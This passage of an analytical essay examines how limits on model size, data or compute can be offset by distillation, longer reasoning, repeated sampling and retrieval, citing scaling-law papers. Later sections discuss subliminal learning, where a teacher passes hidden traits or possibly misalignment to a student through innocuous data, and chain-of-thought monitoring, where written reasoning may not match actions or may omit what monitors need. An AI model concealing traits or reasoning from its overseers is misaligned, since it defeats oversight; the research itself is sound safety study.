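With s at 50%, this is 69 steps for the 99% model and 693 for the 99.9% model. When p is close to 1, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Task length can therefore grow exponentially at a steady rate even as the gains in per-step accuracy shrink.

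This simple model accounts for only part of the capability lost to a ceiling. The reducible loss at 10²⁴ FLOP is about three times the frontier's. If errors per step were proportional to reducible loss, the limited model could manage tasks a third as long, but the capability index implies closer to one forty-seventh. Errors that ruin a task may fall faster than loss, or longer tasks may contain harder steps as well as more of them.

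The formula also assumes that each step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models in practice on a task simple enough that planning and knowledge don't matter. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total without writing out its reasoning.

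They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total right for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking within either family. A limit of 10 billion parameters would allow the two smaller Qwen3 models but not the two larger ones, and a short test could easily miss the lost capability.

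The best of these models, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that failure rate, but the model started out nearly perfect. The models became less reliable as they went along.

To find out why, the team rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation grew longer, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Past mistakes still caused new ones in larger models, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer.

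Making a model larger also barely increased the number of steps it could take in a single turn. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about 1 trillion) could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. Taking the majority answer from several attempts by the same model helped only slightly.

Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law to their results, because neither model family had more than four sizes. They also consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, since real work involves choosing between many possible actions and often allows mistakes to be undone. A limited model that could check its work externally, for example by running the code it wrote, might lose much less over a long task than the compounding formula predicts.

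## What distillation recovers

A developer who has to limit a model's size, data or compute can train it on the outputs of a stronger teacher model instead of on text alone. Developers already make many small models this way. How much of the lost performance distillation recovers depends on which of these is limited and on whether anyone is allowed to train the teacher.

### Learning from a full distribution

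When a language model trains on ordinary text, each position supplies one right answer. Suppose the text reads "She poured herself a cup of" and the next word is "tea". Training raises the probability of "tea" and lowers everything else, including "coffee", which would have been just as sensible. The model has to see many similar sentences before it learns how common each word is. A teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at once, perhaps 45% for "coffee", 40% for "tea" and a little for "soup". The student's training loss at that position is then

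−Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training uses the same formula with p = 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all the others.

A token of text is one sample from the distribution of plausible continuations, while a good teacher model provides an estimate of the whole distribution. Similarly, a student would need many flips to learn that a coin is fair, but could learn it immediately from a teacher that gives the probability of heads as 50%.

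Much of the extra information is in the unlikely tokens. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens out of about 32,000, which raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats. Giving the real text 30% of the weight in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 nats of its value with the full distribution. This is useful because storing full distributions for 2 trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes.

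People also use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training a student in the ordinary way on text generated by a teacher. The student is trained only on samples from the teacher's distribution, but the developer can choose what topics the text covers.

### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge's team, most of it at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In the main experiments the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on text the teacher hadn't trained on. The team varied the size and training of both models and fitted this law to 697 distillation runs:

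L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

- L_S is the student's loss on real text, and L_T is the teacher's.
- L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by training on the same amount of ordinary text.
- N is the student's size, leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into vectors, and D is the number of tokens it learns from.
- The other letters are fitted constants.

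The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for copying it imperfectly. The penalty is the product of three factors. The last shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, and the other two depend on the teacher. With a weak teacher, the middle factor is close to zero, so the student nearly matches the teacher. As the teacher improves, the middle factor rises towards 1 and the first factor, 1/L_T^c₀, keeps growing. A stronger teacher therefore has a lower loss but increases the penalty, and the best teacher balances these two effects.

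The law predicts student losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data don't appear in it, because the teacher's loss, L_T, captures their whole effect. A small teacher trained for longer and a large teacher trained for less time are interchangeable if they have the same loss.

Take a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The team's formula for ordinary training is

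L₀ = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

which gives 2.375 nats. (These losses come from different text and a different tokenizer, so they aren't comparable with those from the Chinchilla law.) The constants of the distillation law are c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A′ = 2243, B′ = 24181, α′ = 0.321, β′ = 0.637 and γ′ = 0.764. With a teacher at 2.2 nats, the three factors of the penalty are 0.134, 0.387 and 2.257. Their product is 0.117, so the student reaches 2.317. Ordinary training would need about 36 billion tokens to get there instead of 20 billion.

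Repeating the calculation for other teachers gives:

| Teacher's loss (nats) | Student's loss (nats) | Change from training on text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.42 | +0.05 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | −0.06 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | −0.10 |
| 1.7 | 2.25 | −0.12 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | −0.08 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. By the team's own formula, even a 12.6-billion-parameter model with unlimited text couldn't get below 1.76.

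### Teachers that are too strong

The table's last row shows the capacity gap, where improving the teacher past some point makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in their training runs too, and they prove that it happens in a simplified setting where a model is a weighted sum of patterns and the total weight is limited. A teacher that uses more patterns than the student can represent spreads its weight over all of them, leaving less on the ones the student can copy. The student then learns those patterns at reduced weight and gets nothing from the others.

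The gap between teacher and student depends on training as well as parameter counts, so extra training can make a teacher too strong for its student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving the student more training changes which teacher suits it best.

The gap also appears in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student was less accurate with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When the researchers gave less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the larger teacher became the better choice. So the gap comes partly from the training method, and developers may be able to shrink it.

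*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that most teachers improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens, including some teachers that were smaller than the student or had seen less text. The balance between learning from text and learning from the teacher was tuned for each pair. Only the 0.7- and 1.7-billion-parameter teachers trained on 10 billion tokens made the student worse on every kind of test.

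A developer with limited model size, data or compute may therefore gain less than expected from access to the strongest frontier model, at least in lowering loss.

### When distillation saves compute

Ordinary training always matches distillation if given enough text and compute. Busbridge's team finds that distillation is more efficient only while the student's training tokens or compute stay below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Even below that threshold, it is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students. For a developer who wants one model and has no teacher, ordinary training on text is more efficient.

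The earlier example shows how thin the saving can be. By the rough rules of 6 operations per parameter for training and 2 for prediction, the costs are:

| Item | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Running a 2.4-billion-parameter teacher on those tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Training that teacher on 48 billion tokens, to reach 2.2 nats | 6.9 × 10²⁰ |
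| Training the student on 36 billion tokens of text instead | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |

Running the teacher cancels the entire compute saving. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher over-trained on 87 billion tokens has the same loss but takes only 0.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to run, so distillation uses about 17% less compute than training on text. Busbridge and colleagues recommend over-trained teachers for this reason. If the teacher's probabilities are already stored, the saving rises to 44%.

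### The size floor stays where it is

A teacher speeds up learning but doesn't change what a model of a given size can represent. For sizes from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, Busbridge's team checked numerically that a student with unlimited data and the best possible teacher reaches the same minimum loss as a model trained on text. With any other teacher, the student's minimum loss is higher.

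By the team's constants, the best teacher would lower the loss of a model capped at 10 billion parameters by about 0.06 nats if the model trained on 200 billion tokens, but by less than 0.01 if it trained on 15 trillion. In the earlier comparison with the frontier, a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens gave up 0.145 nats, of which 0.113 was the size floor. Distillation could recover at most the remaining 0.03, and the distillation law suggests it would recover very little of that.

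This is an extrapolation from runs of at most 512 billion tokens on a single dataset. Companies, including Google with its Gemma models, have also had good results with distillation in pretraining. Still, a developer who already over-trains heavily has probably achieved most of the reduction in pretraining loss that a teacher could provide.

### Distilled reasoning models

Distillation can improve performance on specific tasks far more than it improves pretraining loss. The floor applies to pretraining loss averaged over all kinds of text, so a small model can get much better at one kind, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, while getting slightly worse at predicting others. Ordinary text also seldom includes the false starts and checking that go into solving a problem. A reasoning model writes these out at length, and a student model can learn the procedure from them.

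The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model released in January 2025, trained two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, one on solutions written by R1 and the other by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives the average scores on their reasoning benchmarks as 71.55 for the distilled version and 58.45 for the reinforcement learning version. In a similar comparison by Mistral, with a 24-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91.

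*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous compute and may still perform worse than distillation. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, though, and distillation would look much less efficient if it were included.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this by giving 7-billion-parameter models many attempts at each problem and counting the problems solved at least once. Reinforcement learning didn't extend the set of problems the base model could eventually solve. The distilled model solved many more problems than the base model however many attempts each had, so it had apparently learned methods the base model lacked. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*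 (2025) finds that distillation can work with a small number of examples. After distillation, the student models more often tried several approaches and monitored their own reasoning.

Distillation does not always beat reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning did better on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and it also produced the best 32-billion-parameter model. A different reinforcement-learning recipe did poorly at 32 billion, possibly because its training questions were too easy. Which method does better seems to depend heavily on the quality of the teacher and the questions, so DeepSeek's 13-point margin is not a general estimate of what distillation adds.

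A distilled student model still depends on large models. DeepSeek's developers expect that going beyond current abilities will take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation also reduces safety in a way the scores don't measure. A student trained on R1's solutions has a prediction objective, but it learns to predict a system that was trained by reward. Under a rule that permits only prediction, the student would still learn that system's behaviour from the training text.

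### Which ceilings leave room for a teacher

Distillation needs a capable teacher, so it fits some ceilings much better than others.

| What the ceiling limits | Can a frontier model be the teacher? |
|---|---|
| Size of the models people use | Yes |
| Size of every model anyone trains | No |
| Student's training compute only | Yes, if running the teacher doesn't count |
| Training compute of student and teacher together | No |
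| Text the student trains on | Yes |
| Text that student and teacher train on | No, if it trained on more than the permitted text |

The limit of 10 billion parameters used in the examples permits a larger teacher, because the teacher is no longer needed once the student is trained.

Distillation could reduce loss more in the other example, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that doesn't count the teacher's training. The compute-optimal model under this limit has 96 billion parameters, and the data term contributes 0.070 nats of its reducible loss. A perfect teacher could remove at most that much without changing the student's size, while the gap to the frontier is 0.095 nats. A developer could also build a larger student and train it on fewer tokens. But running a teacher with 2.3 trillion parameters over the student's 1.7 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the limit. If the limit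 counts the compute used to run the teacher, the developer needs a much smaller teacher or far fewer tokens.

A limit on the student's training text is the easiest to get around, because the teacher can pass on what it learned from text the student isn't allowed to train on. A limit meant to keep a subject out of the student would also have to cover the teacher's training text.

Under the MIRI draft's ban on large training runs, developers could keep distilling existing models into student models. The students would gradually match their teachers more closely, but there would be no new, stronger teachers.

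A ceiling that permits a large teacher does not prevent developers from training a system that might have goals of its own. Distillation requires them to train that system and run it on trillions of tokens. Limiting only deployed models could still be worthwhile, since a laboratory can monitor one teacher more closely than the copies millions of people use. But this works only if the laboratory contains the teacher and the student does not acquire such goals from it.

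### Traits a student can inherit

A student copies whatever is in the teacher's outputs, including mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that as students get larger, their agreement with the teacher's wrong answers grows much faster than their agreement with its correct ones. Developers can look for such copied behaviour in the training data, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a less visible form of copying, which they called subliminal learning.

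Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before. They partly explain this result for students that start from the same parameters as the teacher. Under suitable conditions, a training step towards any of the teacher's outputs also moves such a student towards the teacher in general. Their attempts to transfer preferences between unrelated models mostly failed.

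If the effect extends from animals to goals, filtering the training data won't make a student safe. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) raises the possibility that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through harmless data. Later students might pass it on again. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits that reached the first student in a chain faded slowly from one student to the next but didn't disappear.

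Two replications from 2026 disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 lists of numbers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small added component and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for components of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. A Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction.

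Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when training all the parameters, and between models that had little in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For Pythia, a family of small open models, and OLMo, a second family, they found:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those (percentage points) |
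|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect doesn't require theDIstilled student and its teacher to share an origin, but it is much weaker when they don't. This is mildly reassuring for a limit on model size, because a small student can't start from a large teacher's parameters.

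The same team's results for on-policy distillation are less reassuring. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even though neither the prompts nor the student's own text mentioned the animal. Transfer was not consistently stronger between identical models. The preference spreads partly because the teacher's distribution gives some probability to "bear" even where the word never appears. Removing animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's top tokens cut the transfer sharply. Full distributions are efficient because they contain information about words that don't occur in the text, but this also makes them a better channel for unwanted traits. One result is more encouraging for small students. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model acquired little of the preference from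 any larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, though it passed its own preference on to all of them.

Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small models that had only been pretrained. When they used numbers to transfer preferences between different Pythia models, the strongest transfer often came after so much training that the student's language got worse. A preference for bears is also very different from a learned optimizer's objective, because the optimizer would need machinery to pursue that objective as well as the preference itself.

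The context effect that Nief and colleagues found may be the most practical warning for a developer who distils a model under a limit on size, data or compute. A safety test could miss an inherited trait altogether if it opens with a different instruction from the one used in training.

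## What longer reasoning and retrieval recover

Even when a model's size, data or training compute is limited, its developer can spend more computation on each answer. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a small model can write many more tokens than a large one with the same compute. A 10-billion-parameter predictor can write 230 tokens for every token from the 2.3-trillion-parameter frontier model assumed earlier, and the 96-billion-parameter model that fits a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can write 24. The real ratios are probably lower, because many frontier models are likely to be smaller or to use only some of their parameters per token.

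A developer can also let the model look up facts in a collection of documents, so it doesn't have to store them in its parameters.

### Spending more computation on an answer

The simplest method is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. A transformer can read the tokens it has already written, so it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there instead of having to finish in one pass through its layers. A model with 40 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can do up to 40,000 layers of calculation in sequence.

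Another method is to sample many answers to the same question. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the answers differ. The developer can then take the most common answer (majority voting), or have a second model, called a verifier, score the answers and keep the one with the highest score.

A verifier that scores individual steps can also guide a search. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and a program keeps the best few. The model then writes several possible next steps for each, and the process repeats until some of the attempts reach an answer. This saves computation by dropping bad starts early.

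### An early exchange rate

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked when it is better to use compute on answers than on a larger model. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2, given extra compute at answer time, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The test was 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition mathematics problems.

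Suppose a model trains on D_p tokens and later writes D_i tokens of answers. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. A developer who keeps the smaller model and spends the entire saving on its answers can multiply its answer-time compute by

M + 3 × (M − 1) × D_p/D_i

The factor of 3 arises because training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and running the model takes 2. With M = 14, a model that generates 0.16 tokens of answers per training token can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer. If it generates 22 tokens per training token, as a popular product might, it can use only about 16 times as much.

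On easy and medium problems, the small model with extra answer-time compute often did better than the larger model, especially when there were few answers to write. On the hardest problems, which the small model almost never solved in 2,048 attempts, the extra compute helped very little and the larger model was the better choice. Snell and colleagues did not count the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty. They also gave the larger model no extra answer-time compute, so the comparison favors the small one.

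### Measurements on newer models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, used the same 500 problems to test models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with budgets of up to 256 attempts in most experiments. These are some of their results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | One written solution | Majority vote | Best method with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
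| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

With majority voting, the 7-billion-parameter model almost matched a single solution from a model ten times its size. When both models used a verifier, the gap between them shrank from 7 points to 0.8. The gap shrank partly because scores were approaching the maximum, but the smallest models clearly gained the most.

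A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with search also scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B answering once, 75.6% to 71.4%. The smaller model used slightly less compute to answer and about 225 times less in pretraining. On this test, search made up for a gap in training compute nearly half as large as the 500-fold gap between the frontier and the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

Small models compare less well with large ones on harder problems. With 512 attempts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama narrowly beat the 405-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems but got only 10.0% on the 2024 AIME, where the large model got 23.3%. Search raised the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.3% to 36.7% on the AIME. A model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 63.3% without search and 83.3% with it, compared with 79.8% for R1. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 83.3% and 79.8% is about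 one problem. The best models are also now well ahead of R1.

These results are hard to apply to a limit of 10 billion parameters across all the models that help produce an answer, because the verifiers count towards that limit. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.0% on MATH with a 72-billion-parameter verifier and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter verifier, but even the smaller pair has 14 billion parameters in total. To stay within the limit, a developer could split the 10 billion parameters between a smaller predictor and its verifier, or use majority voting, which needs no second model.

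*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating more than 30 billion tokens, and found that the best strategy for using extra compute to answer depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. With the best strategy for each case, performance kept rising as the budget grew. Larger models can benefit from extra compute too, so a fair comparison with a smaller model has to allow it for both.

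### When more attempts help

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An even chance of success takes about 0.69/p attempts. If the model can never produce the right answer, more attempts don't help.

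Using a model's average accuracy in this formula overestimates how many problems repeated attempts will solve. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is 50%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 99.9% of the problems, but they will still solve only half. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* accounts for this by modelling how p varies between problems.

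The paper also adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt is right, and G and γ are fitted constants. Because the terms are added together, more attempts can't remove the size term, just as more training data can't. But a smaller model can make more attempts within the same answer-time budget. In one comparison of two models trained with the same compute, the budget allowed about 27 attempts for the model with 37 million parameters and about one for the model with 901 million. The small model was right at least once on 57.9% of simple reasoning questions, and the large one on 18.4%.

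These scores count a question as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) calls it an "unrealistic assumption" that a perfect checker is available when the model answers. Some tasks have a good checker, such as thorough tests for a program or software that verifies a proof. For most others, identifying the right answer is a serious obstacle.

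Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, measured how many correct answers are lost when a model must choose among several attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58 of 100 grade-school maths problems when it always took the most likely token. When it made four random attempts at each problem, at least one was right on 79 problems, but majority voting and a verifier each picked a right answer on only 62. The gain from 58 to 62 could be due to chance (p = 0.481). The problems also varied in how hard they were for the model. Single random attempts were right 61% of the time, and if that chance had been the same for every problem, four attempts would have included a right answer on about 98 problems rather than 79.

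An imperfect verifier is least useful when right answers are rare. If it accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If 1% of a model's attempts are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, only 15% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more attempts doesn't change this share. To raise it to 90%, the verifier would have to accept only one wrong answer in a thousand.

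The compute needed for sampling also rises steeply with the length of the answer. Suppose the gap of 0.095 nats between the frontier and a model limited to 10²⁴ FLOP applied equally to each token. The limited model would need e^(0.095ℓ) attempts to produce as many right answers of ℓ tokens as the frontier model produces in one. Since each attempt uses 1/24 as much compute, sampling from the limited model would take less compute for answers of up to about 33 tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, it would take 13,000 attempts and more than 500 times the frontier model's compute. The 33-token threshold is only illustrative, because real gaps are uneven and many problems have more than one right answer. But the calculation suggests that a limited model should break long tasks into short steps and check each one, as search with a verifier does.

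### Looking facts up

In retrieval, a program splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and places those passages before the question in the model's input. The passages can supply facts that the model never learned or didn't retain.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and tested them with and without retrieval. They fitted the loss on the right answer with

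L = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^−δ × (D/(10N))^−ζ × log(1 + η × R/10⁹)

Here P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, R is the number of tokens in the document store, and C, δ, ζ and η are fitted constants. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more from retrieval. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, δ is about 0.60, so a model a tenth of the size gains about four times as much, given the same store and the same number of training tokens per parameter.

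A retrieval store with only one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement observed. If this held for a 10-billion-parameter predictor, it would need only about 40 gigabytes of text. Stores of text from the model's own training data gave 72% to 92% of the improvement that new text gave. Retrieval therefore mainly gave the models access to material they had already been trained on, which is encouraging for a model that is limited in size.

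Retrieval reduced loss more for smaller models, but on most of the multiple-choice tests it improved accuracy more for larger models with more training. A retrieved passage can greatly increase the probability that a small model assigns to the right answer and still leave a wrong answer more probable.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found a more severe version of this problem when he gave models passages that were certain to contain the answer. With these passages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without them, and it failed on 42% of those it had got right. Its overall accuracy rose by about 4 points. When an ordinary search program chose the passages, its accuracy was about 3 points lower than with no passages at all.

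I wouldn't generalize from these figures. Pandey compressed most of the models to 4 bits per parameter, didn't train them to use retrieved text, and marked answers wrong unless they matched the expected wording. Looser marking would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The ordinary search program also covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so it seldom found a useful passage.

A small model performs better in a system designed around retrieval. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that small models with suitable retrieval answered questions about scientific papers nearly as well as larger systems, particularly when the answer had to cite its sources. Fine-tuning made the small models less likely to be misled by irrelevant passages. The larger models were still better at complex reasoning and at questions from unfamiliar fields. Retrieval can supply some of the facts that a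 larger model stores in its parameters, but the small model still has to reason from them.

Retrieval also uses resources that aren't counted in training compute. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues that a full comparison has to include building and storing the index, searching it, and processing the extra text. Under a limit on total parameters, the model that converts passages into numbers can take the largest share. Singh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model for this, which would leave 2 billion for the predictor under a limit of 10 billion.

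### What this does to the safety case

Retrieval affects how well a ceiling serves its purpose. A document store can't hold a search procedure, and people can read it, correct it and remove subjects from it much more easily than they can with parameters. But a model that doesn't have to memorize facts has more parameters free for general methods, possibly including search. If the ceiling limits training data to keep a subject away from the model, the document store must exclude that subject too.

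Sampling with a verifier adds an optimizer. The system generates candidate answers and keeps the ones that score best, which fits the definition in Hubinger and colleagues except that programmers built the search. In their toy model, choosing the best of 256 attempts provides 8 bits of selection. This search is easier to control than a learned one, since developers can record every candidate and switch the search off. But the verifier is usually a trained model, and its scores can differ from what the developer wants. Liu and colleagues found that one verifier gave high scores to short, wrong answers. More attempts give such a system more chances to find an answer that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

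One view is that a small model that reasons in writing is safer than a large one that solves the same problem silently. If people can read and check each written token, longer reasoning adds nothing to opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of hidden calculation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that this depth is then proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. A small model usually has fewer layers, so it has to put more of a long calculation into the text, where a monitor can read it.

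The opposing view is that written reasoning can restore the memory and running time lost to a size limit. The text serves as memory, and generating thousands of tokens gives the model time to propose a plan, evaluate it and revise it. The network only has to be large enough to carry out one step at a time. A size limit based on what a model can do in a single pass could therefore be far too high for a model that reasons at length.

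Which view is right depends largely on whether the visible reasoning reflects the calculation that produced the answer, and it doesn't always. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects examples from frontier systems in which the reasoning doesn't match the answer or action that follows. It also explains how training for short reasoning can lead a model to leave out information that a monitor needs but the task doesn't. The paper's training method made reasoning more useful to monitors on three safety benchmarks, so developers can improve that usefulness to some extent.

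Small models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters and found that the link between a model's ability and how much its reasoning revealed was weak and varied by task. On mathematics, the two were positively correlated in the smaller model and negatively correlated in the larger one. A developer would have to measure this for each model and kind of task.

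There is little reason to limit how long a small model reasons unless those measurements are poor. In that case, the ceiling should also limit the tokens and attempts allowed per answer, and the performance given up should be calculated with that limit in place. Limiting the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to one written solution would reduce its score on the MATH problems from 91.0% to 76.8%, and banning written reasoning would probably reduce it much further.

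## Checking the estimate against real small models

Companies keep many models small to make them cheaper to run or to let them fit on a customer's own computer. Their developers work under something close to a size limit, so comparing these models with frontier models gives a rough test of the estimated loss in predictive performance.

### The lag of models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. The largest of these small models have about 33 billion parameters. The comparison covers the science test GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, a combined intelligence index, and LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Epoch AI estimates that small models match a frontier model's score 6 to 12 months after the frontier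 model reaches it, which fits its earlier estimate of a 5 to 22 month lag for open models of any size.

These are some of the scores:

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (frontier) | February 2024 | Not given | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-4o (frontier) | May 2024 | Not given | 49% | 74% |
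| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
| o1 (frontier) | December 2024 | Not given | 75% | 84% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% | 82% |
| Grok 4 (frontier) | July 2025 | Not given | 87% | 87% |

Qwen2.5 32B matched Claude 3 Opus on both tests less than seven months after Opus was released. In LMArena's votes, QwQ-32B was the first small model in the data to pass Opus, in March 2025, a year after Opus's release.

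Most of these models would exceed a limit of 10 billion parameters. Among those under the limit, EXAONE-Deep-7.8B scored 62.6% on GPQA Diamond in March 2025, six months after OpenAI's o1-mini scored 62%. The lag was longer on MMLU-Pro, where the first model under the limit to match GPT-4o came a year after it. On LMArena, the highest-rated model under the limit has 1,225 points, below the 1,275 of GPT-4's June 2023 version. The newest rated model under the limit dates from December 2024, so the lag on LMArena was at least 18 months.

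Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LMArena ratings are consistent with a longer lag, although voters can also favor a model for its style.

The earlier calculations imply a longer lag than Epoch AI found. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a 33-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens an equivalent compute of about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 410 times less than the frontier run. That difference lowers capability by about 1.0 unit on Ho and colleagues' scale. The frontier gained 1.05 units in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, including 0.84 in the last 14 months. At those two rates, the frontier takes 16 to 28 months to gain 1.0 unit. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives a lag of 21 to 36 months.

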